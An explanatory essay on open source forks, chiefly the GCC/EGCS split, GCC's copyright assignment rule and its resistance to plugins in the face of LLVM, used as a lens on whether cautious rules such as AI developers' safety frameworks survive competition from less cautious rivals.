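# Open Source Forks and the Survival of Cautious Rules: Lessons for AI Safety Norms

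## What a fork is and what counts as a cautious rule

In open source software, a fork is a rival project that starts from a copy of another project's code, with its own maintainers and rules. Nobody needs permission to start one, so a project with slow or demanding rules always risks some of its developers taking the code, dropping the rules and competing for the same users. This happened to the compiler GCC, the server platform Node.js and the office suite OpenOffice, among others, and the outcome for the original project varied.

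People concerned with AI safety can learn from these disputes. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release more capable models. A competitor without such a policy can compete for the same customers. Cautious rules in software projects have faced similar pressure for decades, and many of the disputes are over, so their outcomes can be studied.

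### Code, licences and maintainers

Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. A compiler turns it into a form a computer can run, which is very hard to change without the source. Copyright law normally forbids anyone but the owner to copy or alter source code, but an open source licence gives everyone permission to do both in advance. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists the requirements for such a licence. It must let anyone modify the code and distribute the result on the same terms, and it may not exclude any person, group or field of use. The source must come in the form a programmer would want to work on, without deliberate scrambling. The annotations explain that for software to improve rapidly, people must be able to experiment with changes and distribute them, as well as read the code. An open source licence therefore allows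 someone to copy an entire project and start a competing one.

The licence does not specify whose changes go into the original project's own copy. The maintainers, who have authority to accept changes and make releases, decide that. They keep the code in a repository, which stores the current text and its history. People with commit access can change the repository directly, while everyone else submits a proposed change, called a patch, and waits for someone to approve it. Every so often the maintainers pick a state of the code, test it and publish it as a numbered version, called a release, which is all that most users ever use.

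Programmers also use the word "fork" for something more ordinary. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, anyone can make a personal copy of a project with a click. According to GitHub's *About forks*, a person without write access can change the copy and then propose the changes to the original project through a "pull request". Karl Fogel, in the *Forks* section of *Producing Open Source Software*, a handbook for people who run such projects, attributes the newer meaning largely to GitHub's decision to call these copies forks rather than clones. He considers them harmless, since most projects now get their work done through them. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, by Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, describes the same shift. Forking used to mean splitting off an independent line of development, which observers often criticised because it could fragment a community. Developers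 now encourage newcomers to fork in order to contribute.

The meaning of "social fork" varies between sources. Researchers generally use it for a routine GitHub copy and call a rival fork a "hard fork", but Fogel lists "social fork" as another name for a rival fork. Only rival forks endanger a project's rules, and "fork" means a rival fork in all the cases below.

### What a fork cannot copy

A new fork starts with all of the code but not the original project's name. The Open Source Definition lets a licence require modified versions to use a different name or version number, so that users know who is responsible for their software and authors can protect their reputations. Fogel notes that when both sides claim the old name, whoever owns the trademark or controls the web address usually settles the dispute. Money and hardware also stay with their owners.

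Whoever starts a fork has to persuade maintainers one at a time, and some are not free to choose. If most of a project's developers work for one company and the company opposes the fork, Fogel expects them to stay with the original project whatever they privately think. Users tend to keep the software they are used to. Many get it through an operating system distributor, which collects programs into a ready-made system, so a distributor's choice of which version to package can switch thousands of people who never heard of the dispute.

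All of this depends on trust. In *Homesteading the Noosphere*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1998) observed that open source licences give everyone the same rights, but programmers in practice distinguish sharply between "official" patches, which the recognised maintainers have approved, and "rogue" patches from third parties, which people generally do not trust. He defined a project's owner as whoever the community recognises as having the exclusive right to redistribute modified versions, a right that no licence confers. Fogel goes further and says that which side is the "real" project depends only on what enough people come to believe. The term "original project" therefore means only the project whose code came first, not the one that deserved to keep the users.

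This is why a fork with identical code can fail, and why it does little damage to the original project unless developers and users leave.

### Four kinds of cautious rule

A cautious rule delays, filters or forbids something to prevent harm. The harm might be a crash, a security hole, a legal claim, or a company's closed version of work that volunteers gave away. Such rules are easiest to sort by when they act.

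Some cautious rules govern who may contribute. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the nonprofit behind GCC, requires everyone who writes code for the packages it owns to sign a copyright assignment, which transfers the contributor's copyright to the foundation. In *Why the FSF Gets Copyright Assignments from Contributors*, the law professor Eben Moglen explains that under United States law only a copyright holder, or someone to whom the holder has assigned the copyright, can enforce the licence. If a work has many authors, successful enforcement depends on the cooperation of all of them. Where appropriate, the foundation also wants a disclaimer from the programmer's employer, who might otherwise have a claim to the code. According to a note from January 2025, users may have other legal routes to the source code, but the copyright holder is still best placed to act. The requirement creates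 paperwork, which is most burdensome for people who want to contribute only one small fix.

Other rules govern how maintainers review changes. A project might require a second maintainer to read and approve every patch, including patches from its most senior people. The second reader can catch mistakes the first one missed, but contributors have to wait longer.

Release rules determine when a version reaches the public. A project might hold back a new version until it passes its tests on every supported type of computer, even if a fault on a machine few people own delays finished features for months.

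The remaining kind of rule limits what others may do with the result. The main example is the copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same free terms. The FSF's General Public License (GPL) is the best known. A permissive licence has no such condition, so others can build closed products from the code. The Open Source Definition leaves rather little room for limits other than copyleft, because it rules out restrictions on fields of use. A project cannot forbid military use, for example, and still count as open source.

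Copyright assignment can protect a licence or undermine it, because a sole copyright holder is in the best position to enforce the licence and is also able to change it, as an article on the Linux news site LWN notes. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Dawn Foster, 2024) examines companies that changed their licences in this way. Since 2018, about 18 company-run projects have moved from open source licences to more restrictive ones, usually in the hope of more revenue. A few of those moves provoked forks: OpenSearch from Elasticsearch, OpenTofu from Terraform, and Valkey from Redis. The new licences do not count as cautious in the sense meant here, because their restrictions protected a company's income. Forks against them are therefore weak evidence of whether people will accept a rule that exists to prevent harm.

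Foster also quotes the software researcher David Wheeler on the reasons people give for forking, and Wheeler's list fits the four kinds fairly well. It includes complaints that maintainers accept changes too slowly, that outsiders have no way into the governance, and that the licence gets in the way. It also includes the complaint that changes arrive too fast for users to absorb. So the cautious side can fork too, although the more common worry is a permissive rival, meaning a competitor that drops or loosens a cautious rule.

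### Loose rules and loose licences

"Permissive" can describe a project's governance or its licence, and projects are often permissive in one sense but strict in the other. A rival project with permissive governance therefore need not use a permissive licence. It can take patches from nearly anyone and release every week under a copyleft licence that forbids all closed versions. Another project can use a permissive licence while its maintainers argue over every line.

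The difference affects what happens after a split. If both sides stay under the GPL, each can keep using the other's improvements. An O'Reilly guide to licensing suggests that this may hasten a reunion, though it gives the text editor GNU Emacs, which split and stayed split, as a counterexample. If the licences differ, copying may be possible in only one direction. A copyleft fork can use new code from a permissively licensed original, but the original cannot use the fork's code without accepting copyleft terms for the combined program. The side with the stricter licence can then use its rival's work as well as its own, which gives it a competitive advantage that a slow review queue does not obviously provide.

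### Exit, voice and the taboo on forking

Forking influences projects mostly through the threat of a fork. The economist Albert Hirschman explained the general mechanism in 1970 and summarised it in a dictionary entry, *Exit and Voice* (2018 edition). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers learn little from exit, because people who leave seldom explain what was wrong. They can learn more from voice, but complaining takes effort and managers may ignore it. A credible threat to leave makes complaints harder to ignore. *Open Source Communities and Forks* (Viseur and Charleux, 2021) treats the fork as a new form of exit that open source licences make possible. It is an unusually strong form because dissatisfied developers can copy the project and don't need an existing alternative to move to.

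In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, another chapter of his handbook, Fogel argues that a project's leader has to govern by consent because contributors can copy the whole project and continue it elsewhere. Programmers like to call this leader a "benevolent dictator", and bad decisions rarely lead to revolt "because the dictator compromises first". The article *Governance without rules* compares open source projects with the bodies that write technical standards. Open source projects can manage with fewer written rules because people can leave, whereas work on a standard is harder to move elsewhere, so standards bodies need slow, protective procedures to keep the process fair.

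*Perspectives on Code Forking and Sustainability in Open Source Software* claims that the possibility of forking acts as an invisible hand that keeps code open and lets the version that best serves the community survive. This is plausible for harms the community itself feels, but much less plausible for a rule that protects someone else. Only people who could run a fork can credibly threaten one, which means active developers and the companies that pay them. Someone with an old computer, or someone whose data a security hole would expose, can't make a comparable threat. Maintainers who give way to the most credible threat will therefore tend to give way on rules that annoy contributors, regardless of whom those rules protect.

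Exit can also protect a rule. Hirschman noticed that complaints inside an organisation often die down when its most vocal critics leave. If the developers who hated the review queue all move to the fork, those who remain may defend the queue more firmly than before, although their project will be smaller.

Custom long discouraged forking even where licences allowed it. Raymond reported strong social pressure against it among programmers, who forked only on a plea of dire necessity, and then renamed the project and justified themselves at length in public. In twenty years of watching hundreds of projects, he could count the serious breaches of this and related customs on his fingers. That is one man's recollection, but it agrees with a later survey, cited by Foster, that found only 13 forks before 1998. The Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of programmers' slang, calls forking "a Bad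 Thing" in its entry for *forked* and mentions wasted effort and bitter arguments over legitimacy. Raymond attributed the taboo to reputation. He argued that if programmers wanted only to use the software, a second version would not harm them and they would need no taboo, so they must be getting something else from their projects that a fork dilutes. Fogel, writing for a later generation, still advises developers to fork only as a last resort and not to threaten a fork to win an argument, since everyone knows that a fork without developers soon dies.

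The taboo against forking makes people argue about a cautious rule before they leave over it. This gives maintainers time to explain what the rule is for or find a less burdensome way to get the same protection.

### Three questions for each case

Knowing which project won a fork doesn't tell us whether a cautious rule survived or whether users are less safe. Suppose a project requires two reviewers for every change to keep security holes out, and a rival that requires only one draws away most of the users. The original maintainers might drop the second reviewer and win the users back, in which case the project would survive without its rule. Users might be no less safe, since automatic tests may by then catch what the second reviewer used to catch. Or the maintainers might keep the rule and carry on with a tenth of their users, so that it protects hardly anybody.

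So for each case we need to know whether the project survived, whether the rule survived, and whether what the rule protected survived. The last is the hardest to establish, because the benefit of a cautious rule is mostly harm that did not happen, and few projects record that.

The forks people remember are also a biased sample. GCC and OpenOffice are famous partly because the original gave way. Fogel says that "most forks do not succeed", and a fork that folds after a few months leaves little trace, so a list of famous cases makes caution look weaker than it is. But every collection of forks, even one that includes cases where the cautious side won, also leaves out some of caution's defeats, because no fork takes place when a maintainer relaxes a rule as soon as somebody mentions forking.

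## GCC and EGCS: a stability-first compiler project and its faster fork

GCC is a compiler, so a fault in it can make a program crash even when the programmer's source code is correct. These faults are hard to catch in advance, partly because GCC also optimises programs, rewriting them in a series of steps to make them run faster, and each step works on the output of the earlier ones. In the October 1998 mailing list thread *GCC2 merging*, the developer Richard Earnshaw explained that a small change to an early step can completely change how a later one behaves, which makes the later one "a nightmare" to test. GCC also has to work on many kinds of computer. According to GCC's *A Brief History of GCC*, by 1999 Cygnus, a company that sold support for the compiler, covered more than 175 combinations of the machine it runs on and the machine it produces code for.

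Richard Stallman, founder of the FSF, released the first test version of GCC in March 1987. He intended it as the compiler for GNU, the free operating system he was building. Ten years later GCC was also part of the FSF's publicity for GNU, and even the developers who left accepted that this made stability "paramount" for the foundation, as D.V. Henkel-Wallace (1997) wrote in *A new project to merge the existing GCC forks*.

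The FSF protected that stability by controlling what went into GCC. According to Michlmayr's *GCC*, a case study of how the project makes releases, few people at the time could change the code, the mailing list was by invitation only, and the public could not get the development snapshots, which are copies of the code between releases. Many of the assumptions linking one part of GCC to another existed only in people's heads, and Richard Kenner, the maintainer, had become steadily stricter about making contributors write them down.

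Because GCC put stability first, a good deal of work that its developers had tested never reached a release. Some had tried for years to get their work accepted, and many kept their own versions instead. Cygnus had one for its customers, a group called pgcc had one tuned for Intel's Pentium processor, and the people writing a Fortran compiler on top of GCC had another. Henkel-Wallace complained that it was "almost as if we each had a proprietary compiler".

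Some of this work was not ready for general use. Marc Espie, another participant in the 1998 thread, warned that pgcc's Pentium-specific shortcuts could make GCC unusable on other processors unless someone cleaned them up first. So the maintainers had reason to be selective, but they had no reliable way to accept good work.

### The announcement of August 1997

Henkel-Wallace, who worked at Cygnus, announced the fork on 15 August 1997. He called it EGCS, pronounced "eggs", and presented it as a merger of the private versions. He said the FSF's needs now conflicted with the aims of many people who had improved GCC over the years. His partial list of members named 25 people, including himself. They came from the Linux, Fortran, Intel and embedded systems groups, and several were among GCC's most active developers. Jim Wilson became the maintainer, Jason Merrill took charge of the C++ part,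 and Craig Burley kept maintaining the Fortran part for both projects.

The fork started from a development snapshot of 3 August (EGCS's later release notes give 2 August). The newest release series, 2.7, was 18 months old by Henkel-Wallace's count, so starting from the snapshot gave EGCS everything GCC's developers had done since. The new maintainers added a first batch from the backlog, including the Fortran compiler and an instruction scheduler from IBM's laboratory in Haifa. The scheduler reorders a program's instructions so that the processor can run them faster.

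Henkel-Wallace promised the FSF that the new project would not damage the stability of the original, which the developers called gcc2. He also promised that contributors would keep assigning their copyright to the FSF "exactly as before" and that EGCS would pass all its code to the gcc2 maintainers for eventual inclusion.

The first promise was easy to keep literally, because changing one copy of the code cannot break another. But a fork can also weaken the original by taking away the people who repair it, and about that Henkel-Wallace said only that he expected the two communities to overlap.

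EGCS was looser than GCC about who could take part and when code went in. According to EGCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone could join the mailing list and download weekly snapshots, and people in charge of a component would get commit access to it. The maintainers would still reject patches and demand documentation. They would accept code that needed wider testing, but not code that was "simply ill-conceived". They admitted that the pace would make the compiler less stable at first, but expected it to end up more stable than before. They did not recommend the early versions to everyone. H.J. Lu, one of the 25, told Linux users in *egcs* (1997) to keep their existing compiler unless they were comfortable building one from source.

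### Twenty months with two compilers

The fork fell behind its own schedule. Henkel-Wallace had planned a first release for the end of August, and the project had hoped for three by the end of the year, but it made only one, on 3 December 1997. Three bug-fix releases followed by mid-May 1998. According to EGCS's release notes (1997), the last of them fixed problems that Red Hat, a Linux distributor, had found while preparing its next version.

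Running two projects caused problems that neither would have had alone. Soon after the first EGCS release, the gcc2 developers changed how compiled programs handle certain errors, so C++ libraries built with EGCS 1.0 might not work with the forthcoming GCC 2.8.0. The gcc2 maintainers declined to support the older method because it had never been official. EGCS then supported both methods.

Distributors were slow to switch, and mostly did so one language at a time. In July 1998 Frank Sweetser (1998), a Red Hat user, wrote that Red Hat 5.1 used the old GCC 2.7 for C and EGCS for C++ on Intel machines, but EGCS for everything on Sparc and Alpha machines. That September Cristian Gafton (1998) of Red Hat explained that the next version would leave out EGCS 1.1 because its changes to the C++ library would have forced Red Hat to ship yet another compatibility package.

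Debian, a distributor run by volunteers, also used both compilers, and kept the old one mainly for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernels of the 2.0 series could malfunction when compiled with EGCS. Ray Dassen, who helped maintain Debian's compiler packages, blamed the kernel, whose source relied on behavior of the old compiler that no later version shared. But users are harmed when their machines stop working, whoever is at fault. A slow compiler project protects, among other things, software that works only because the compiler hasn't changed.

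By February 1999 Dassen saw few signs of active development in the original project. Debian had no packages of GCC 2.8.1, and he hoped the FSF would "bless" EGCS as the standard GCC. So when distributors kept the stable compiler, they kept the old 2.7 series rather than adopting the cautious maintainers' latest release.

In a May 1998 discussion titled *egcs as the standard linux compiler* (Fitzner, 1998), EGCS developer Joe Buck reported that almost all of GCC's maintainers now worked on EGCS. Another participant, Paul Smith, found that disturbing because he feared that developers would add features for Linux and neglect the dull work of keeping GCC running on less common machines. Ulrich Drepper of Cygnus answered that the company had many customers on other processors and could not neglect them. Smith's worry was reasonable, but in this case some owners of less common machines were paying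 a company that employed EGCS developers.

### From a promise to a handover

EGCS was supposed to feed its finished work back into GCC, but this mostly failed. In April 1998, Stallman asked for volunteers to move mature features into GCC and asked EGCS to slow down in the meantime (Stallman 1998, *Please help merge the major changes*). Buck suggested instead that GCC merge into EGCS and that the stable branch of EGCS take the name GCC. He added that this branch was already considerably more stable than GCC 2.8.1.

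The argument peaked in October, when someone on the mailing lists called the word "experimental" in the fork's name a polite fiction. Stallman replied that he had initially objected to the fork because he thought it would become permanent. Henkel-Wallace had then promised to prevent that by designating the new branch for experimental use only, but Stallman thought he had not kept the promise. David Edelsohn, an EGCS developer at IBM, answered that he and his colleagues had promised in good faith, and that gcc2 had been too slow to incorporate their work.

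Kenner denied that gcc2 had refused the work. He wrote that he and Stallman had tried hard to find people to submit it, and only one person had come forward. Edelsohn said that he had volunteered too, but that Kenner had made it so difficult that he ran out of time. Jeff Law, a leading EGCS developer, wrote that he had stopped giving much time to gcc2 because working there was too frustrating, and that he would have quit GCC development without EGCS. If others felt the same, GCC would have lost some of these developers even without a fork. Kenner's own procedures were part of the reason he had so few volunteers.

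None of them could show which compiler was more reliable. Kenner said there was "no way to know", because neither project tested each function separately against a specification. Charles Hannum replied that EGCS at least had a formal test suite and used it to find bugs. A third participant, James Mansion, proposed as a compromise that the official GCC adopt stable EGCS releases once they passed agreed tests.

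On 13 October, two days after complaining of the broken promise, Stallman wrote that he was open to having the EGCS team become GCC's maintainers. On 10 November EGCS announced its 13-person steering committee, which had until then worked informally. The committee was meant to prevent "any particular individual or company from having control" (*Announcing the egcs steering committee*, 1998). That mattered because Cygnus employed so many of the developers. Geoff Keating (2000), who worked there, later said the company had made sure that its staff never formed a majority.

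GCC's own history mentions only a long negotiation behind the scenes, not the terms of the settlement. Stallman (1999) announced the result on 15 April 1999 in *New maintenance team for GCC*. The EGCS committee became GCC's official maintainer and changed its name to the GCC Steering Committee, and the EGCS repository became GCC's. Development would continue much as it had in EGCS, and Law would manage releases. Stallman thanked Kenner for his work. The first joint release, GCC 2.95, came out that July.

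EGCS developers have said that they wanted to show the FSF a better way of working, and that they took care to avoid a permanent split and kept Stallman informed. rsidd (2009), a reader commenting on LWN, gave a less flattering account and thought the FSF was "bowing to the inevitable" because most serious users had already switched.

The distributors' choices support this only partly. C++ programmers had largely switched by early 1999, but Debian and Red Hat's Intel version still used the old GCC for C when Stallman made his offer. The developers, however, had moved to EGCS. The FSF could have refused to merge, but it would have been left with an official compiler and hardly anyone to work on it. EGCS had demonstrated its method and, in doing so, removed the FSF's main alternative to merging. The FSF still held the copyright in the new code, which made the merger much easier to accept.

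### What became of the caution

GCC gave up its rule of accepting changes slowly, but it still reviewed them. In Michlmayr's account of the later project, every patch goes to the public mailing list for review and needs approval from a maintainer appointed by the committee. The project had more of these maintainers than before, and anyone could now watch them work.

Quality control became more explicit. For GCC 2.95 the developers ran regression tests, which check that features that worked in earlier versions still work. They aimed for no regressions compared with EGCS 1.1.2, and GCC's test results show that they met this goal on 16 of 17 platforms, all except a version of Unix from the company SCO. Because these results compare the merged compiler with the fork, they don't show whether it was as dependable as the old GCC. Buck (2000) later described a broader rule for the bug-fix release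 2.95.2, which was not allowed to fail any test that earlier releases had passed.

GCC 3.0 was harder to release. In March 2001 the committee decided that its release criteria were too ambitious for the people available. The release manager, Mark Mitchell (2001), announced in *GCC 3.0 Status Report* that the release would concentrate on new functions, with stability still a focus and the quality of the generated code a secondary priority. GCC 3.0 came out in June, nearly two years after 2.95, and the committee later admitted that the release was late and supported fewer kinds of machine than they had wanted.

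The GCC Steering Committee responded in July 2001 with a staged development plan. It divided each development cycle into three stages of two months:

- In stage 1, developers could make changes of any kind, including major ones.
- In stage 2, they could make only smaller improvements.
- In stage 3, they could only fix bugs.

After that, the maintainers would split off a release branch and spend two more months on repairs. Developers had to build any major change on a separate branch and test it on three targets with different processor families before merging it. If a patch broke something on an important platform and nobody promised a fix within 48 hours, two people with authority over that part of the code could remove the patch. Its author could appeal to the committee, but the patch stayed out during the appeal. A serious regression on an important platform would put an automatic hold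 on the release, which only the committee could lift.

Under the old arrangement, contributors had waited years with no assurance that their work would ever be merged. The committee calculated that under the new plan, a finished branch would wait at most four months. Much of the caution had moved from merging code to releasing it, and new work still went through tests and a bug-fixing period before it reached users.

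The plan was hard to carry out with volunteers. Under GCC's criteria for version 3.1, the release had to pass every test that the previous one had passed. Three days before the planned date in April 2002, Mitchell postponed it. He wrote in *GCC 3.1 Release* (2002) that the amount of breakage since 3.0 "continues to amaze me", and that about 30 bugs remained. The release came out a month late. In a discussion with Edelsohn in January 2003, he said he had become more "flexible" about the criteria because the project lacked the resources to meet them. GCC's 2003 criteria explicitly allowed the committee to release a version that did not meet them.

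Releases were also slow again. The plan implied a new version every six months, but most of those between 2002 and 2006 took nine to twelve. Michlmayr attributes this partly to a busy release manager and partly to the difficulty of reducing known regressions to 100, which the developers had to do before they could start a release branch. GCC was no longer slow to accept changes but still released fairly slowly, and this time nobody forked it over that. According to Phoronix's *GCC 15 Compiler Development Shifts From Features To Bug Fixing*, the developers of GCC 15 still used the development stages, with an added fourth stage in which they normally fix only regressions.

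The written rules for quality control were stricter after the merger than before it, and the postponement of 3.1 shows that they could delay a release in practice. It is less clear whether users got a more reliable compiler, because nobody had measured reliability under the old rules and the first major version under the new management had its own problems.

### Copyright assignment, kept until 2021

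EGCS kept the copyright assignment rule, which was sensible if its developers hoped to rejoin GCC. Because they kept collecting signatures, the FSF could adopt the whole EGCS repository at once. Otherwise, it would have had to waive its own rule, or track down every contributor and replace the work of anyone who refused to sign. By accepting this rule, which was tiresome but didn't stop them working, the developers made it easier for the FSF to relax the rule that had been blocking their work.

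The requirement lasted another 22 years. On 1 June 2021, Edelsohn (2021) announced for the steering committee, in *Update to GCC copyright assignment policy*, that GCC would accept contributions with or without a copyright assignment. Contributors could instead add a line to each change certifying that they had the right to submit it. The committee noted that the Linux kernel and many other large projects did the same, but gave little other explanation.

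When others on the mailing list asked for a reason, GCC developer Jonathan Wakely said that people writing new features for GCC's C++ library had already moved their work elsewhere to avoid assigning copyright, and that other contributors wanted to do the same. Alfred Szmidt objected that this could not be the reason, because GCC's mission statement already allowed libraries to include unassigned code. Relations with the FSF probably played a part too. FOSSlife's *GCC Steering Committee Relaxes Copyright Requirement* describes the decision as one of several steps the committee took to distance itself from the foundation after Stallman returned to its board.

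Szmidt also argued that the decision belonged to the head of the GNU project and the FSF's lawyers, not to the committee. Stallman had appointed the committee as GCC's maintainer in 1999, but by 2021 it called GCC "an autonomous project". It did not consult GCC's contributors publicly before making the change, and several of them complained. José Marchesi, whose employer contributed to GCC, said he would now have to involve his managers and probably lawyers.

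Other critics worried about losing what the rule had protected. Mark Wielaard understood why people no longer wanted to assign copyright to the FSF, but he thought that dividing the copyright among many owners would make the licence harder to enforce, and he proposed finding another organisation to hold it. Kenner, who still followed the list, pointed out that GCC sometimes needs to add an exception to the licence of a particular file, and could no longer do so freely once someone who had kept their copyright had changed that file. Merrill considered this a small loss, because GCC's licence already allows later versions of the GPL and he saw little need for any other change.

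The day after the announcement, Moglen (2021), in *GCC Drops Requirement of Copyright Assignment to FSF*, gave his legal opinion that nothing had changed for people who use, modify or redistribute GCC, since the compiler stayed under the same copyleft licence. Users therefore kept their rights, although enforcing them may have become harder. Nobody had to start a rival compiler to end the assignment rule because, on Wakely's account, it was enough that contributors had begun to take their work elsewhere.

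## GCC's resistance to plugins and the rise of LLVM

LLVM, which became GCC's main free rival, began as an academic project with its own code rather than as a fork, although in its early years it used GCC to read source files. It belongs here because it competed with GCC for the same developers without one of GCC's cautious rules. For years the FSF had refused to give other programs easy access to GCC's inner workings, because companies might use that access to attach closed components. This rule is closer to an AI safety rule than the slow merging that provoked EGCS is, because it withheld a useful capability from everybody to stop a few from misusing it. The slow merging had kept unfinished work away from users.

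Anyone could have forked GCC and dropped the restriction, but the fork would have stayed under the GPL. A company that wanted to keep its additions closed source therefore needed a compiler that wasn't built from GCC's code.

### How a company could attach closed code

A compiler works in stages, as LWN's article *GCC unplugged* (2007) explains. A front end reads source code in one programming language and turns it into an internal form called the intermediate representation. GCC's optimiser works on this form, and a back end turns the result into instructions for a particular processor. For example, the source line "x = a + b * 2" might become two steps: multiply b by 2 and give the result a temporary name, then add a to it and call the sum x. Because the front ends reduce every language to simple steps like these, the same optimiser can work on all of them.

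Other programs could use this representation too. A tool that searches for bugs, or an editor that suggests how to complete a line, must determine what each name in the program refers to, and the front end has already done this. The easiest way to give such tools access is to allow plugins, which are pieces of code that the compiler can load as it runs, without being rebuilt.

*Welcome (Finally!) to the GCC Runtime Library Exception* (Kuhn, 2009) described how a company could exploit plugins. A small plugin would save GCC's intermediate representation to a file. A separate, closed program would read the file, optimise the code and write a new file, which a plugin would load back into GCC to finish compiling. The company would have to publish its plugins, because the GPL covers works derived from GCC. But the closed program would only read and write a file format, so Kuhn thought it would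 usually not count as derived from GCC, just as OpenOffice is not derived from Microsoft Word merely because it can open Word files. The company could then keep the optimiser, the most valuable part, to itself.

The FSF had already faced a similar attempt by NeXT, Steve Jobs's computer company. Stallman recalled in 2014 that Jobs had asked him whether NeXT could distribute its front end for the language Objective-C without source code and let users link it to GCC themselves. The FSF insisted on the GPL, and NeXT had to release the front end as free software. In January 2000 Stallman argued that GCC had free support for C++ and Objective-C only because the companies that wrote that support had no "feasible" way to use their work outside GCC.

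Kenner was explaining why the GNU project would almost certainly reject any change that turned GCC's back end into a library for other programs to use. One developer in the discussion was writing a decompiler, which works backwards from machine code, and releasing it under the GPL. He wanted GCC to read and write its intermediate representation as text, and expected to need GCC as a library later. He said he would fork GCC if he had to, though he was sure the work would be miserable. Kenner replied that if the FSF accepted a change whose main purpose was to let closed code connect to GCC, someone could argue that the FSF had agreed to closed code. He doubted the argument would succeed, but saw no reason to invite it.

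By November 2007 the dispute had moved to plugins. A researcher in software verification asked about them in Fleury (2007), *Progress on GCC plugins ?*, and Buck answered that the "holdups" were not technical and that Stallman was worried about closed code. Another participant, Brendon Costa, had written a free tool for checking how C++ programs handle errors. He had to modify GCC itself to get the data, so anyone who distributed such a tool ended up distributing a whole compiler.

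Two other GCC developers, Ian Lance Taylor and Diego Novillo, argued that the restriction barely hindered companies. Sun Microsystems had already joined GCC's front end to its own closed code generator. Taylor said that translating GCC's representation into the company's own was the hard part, and that connecting the translator took only a few lines of code. Kenner still wanted to make such connections "as technically hard as possible". He believed they violated the GPL, but thought the FSF would be unwise to sue unless the company had combined everything into one program.

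Sun's compiler is good evidence for Taylor and Novillo's argument, since it shows that a company with a compiler team could work around GCC's resistance to plugins. That resistance often stopped researchers who had only a few months for a project. Taylor also warned that GCC would become irrelevant as new programmers learned to work on other free compilers.

### LLVM and the offer of 2005

One such compiler, LLVM, was already well advanced. Apple had hired its leading developer, Chris Lattner, and on 18 November 2005 he proposed joining LLVM to GCC. *LLVM/GCC Integration Proposal* (Lattner, 2005) described LLVM as a set of libraries with well-defined interfaces. Its intermediate representation had a full published specification, and developers could save it as readable text or in an equivalent compressed form and pass it between tools. LLVM's developers thus offered openly what the FSF was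 trying to keep inside GCC. They also used a permissive licence, so a company could build a closed product from LLVM without workarounds involving files and plugins.

Lattner had already connected LLVM's optimiser and code generator to GCC's front end with about 4,000 lines of new code. The combination was not ready for general use. It lacked support for debugging information and for assembly code embedded in C programs, and LLVM had stable back ends for only two processor families. Apple was paying to add the two missing features. Lattner offered the connecting code under the GPL, with its copyright assigned to the FSF. He said he personally believed that LLVM's contributors would also assign their copyright if GCC's developers wanted LLVM as a long-term part of GCC.

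GCC's developers neither accepted the offer nor clearly refused it. Edelsohn said he would take the matter to the steering committee and the FSF once they had settled the licensing question and knew that LLVM was a viable option. Novillo thought the other developers needed convincing first, and he expected that combining LLVM with GCC would slow the compiler at first and duplicate parts of it.

Stallman learned of the offer more than nine years later, during an argument about the text editor Emacs. At first he thought that accepting it would have replaced most of GCC with code that lacked copyleft, defeating GCC's purpose. After reading Lattner's message, he wrote in February 2015, "I am stunned to see that we had this offer," and said that with hindsight he wished the FSF had accepted it.

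Accepting the offer might not have achieved what Stallman hoped. The LWN reader rsidd (2015), in *Emacs and LLDB*, pointed out that the offer depended on GCC adopting LLVM's modular design, which Stallman was still resisting. Lattner had also given only his own opinion of what LLVM's contributors would do. Even if they had all signed over their copyrights, the FSF could have put only later versions under the GPL, and Apple could have forked the last permissive one.

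### The Runtime Library Exception

The FSF eventually found a way to allow plugins without giving up its aim. When GCC compiles a program, it adds parts of its runtime library, which is GCC's own support code, to the compiled program. If that library were under the GPL alone, anyone who distributed a program compiled with GCC would have to put the whole program under the GPL. The FSF had never wanted this, so it had always granted an exception that let people distribute compiled programs on any terms.

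In January 2009 the Free Software Foundation made that permission depend on what software the programmer uses to turn source code into finished low-level code. Its *GCC Runtime Library Exception Rationale and FAQ* explains that programmers keep the permission if they use GCC, with or without additions whose licences are compatible with the GPL, or if they use an entirely closed compiler. If they mix GCC with closed software at this stage, they lose the permission and have to distribute the resulting program under the GPL.

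The drafters also dealt with the workaround of saving the intermediate representation to a file. Under the exception, a saved representation does not count as finished output, so a closed optimiser that reads the file and changes the code is still part of the compilation. A company could write such an optimiser, but its customers could use it only on programs they were willing to release under the GPL. Companies that sell closed software, the most likely buyers, would have little use for it.

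This rule was much narrower than a ban on plugins. Researchers could publish free plugins, and programmers could keep using closed tools before and after compilation. Taylor, who thought the FSF's fear was twenty years out of date, called the idea "legal jujitsu" in 2008.

In a passage that Taylor quoted in his reply, Lattner objected that a licence for support libraries was a strange place to regulate compiler plugins, since programmers could already choose other libraries. Taylor conceded that the approach could damage GCC's community, but he saw no other way to get the FSF to accept plugins.

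The narrower rule took a long time to write. Edelsohn and Moglen had thought of it before work on version 3 of the GPL began, and the drafting alone took sixteen months. After publication, developers found ambiguities in it, such as whether the intermediate code used by Java counted as source code. *Developments in the GCC world* (Edge, 2009) reported that GCC 4.4 had met its quality targets by mid-March, but that Stallman had asked the steering committee to wait for the lawyers. The wait also delayed new features meant for GCC 4.5, the version that introduced plugins. Kuhn, who led the drafting, later wrote that the exception "came too late" and should have appeared with the new GPL in June 2007.

 

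Kuhn made that criticism in *GCC, LLVM, Copyleft, Companies, and Non-Profits* (2014) and said the FSF's outside law firm had ignored his calls for urgency for nearly a year.

The exception also had a gap, because it works only if the finished program contains GCC's support code. Stallman pointed out in January 2015 that a plugin could export the whole program to another back end, such as LLVM's, and that the result would probably not use GCC's library. David Engster, an Emacs contributor, had already argued in the same discussion that plugins had been available for almost five years and that, to his knowledge, nobody had used them to feed a closed back end. This may mean that the condition worked, but it may also mean that companies no longer needed GCC, since they could build on LLVM without any such condition.

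### The dispute of 2014

By 2014 LLVM had its own front end for C and related languages, called Clang, and no longer needed GCC's. On 21 January 2014 Raymond asked the GCC and Emacs mailing lists, in a message titled *clang and FSF's strategy* (Raymond, 2014), whether the FSF should keep restricting GCC. He argued that the restriction had lost its purpose, because companies that wanted to extend a free compiler could now use Clang. In his view, it now only hindered GCC and helped Clang, whose developers openly gave the FSF's policy as a major reason for their work. He expected Clang to threaten GCC's dominance within three to five years.

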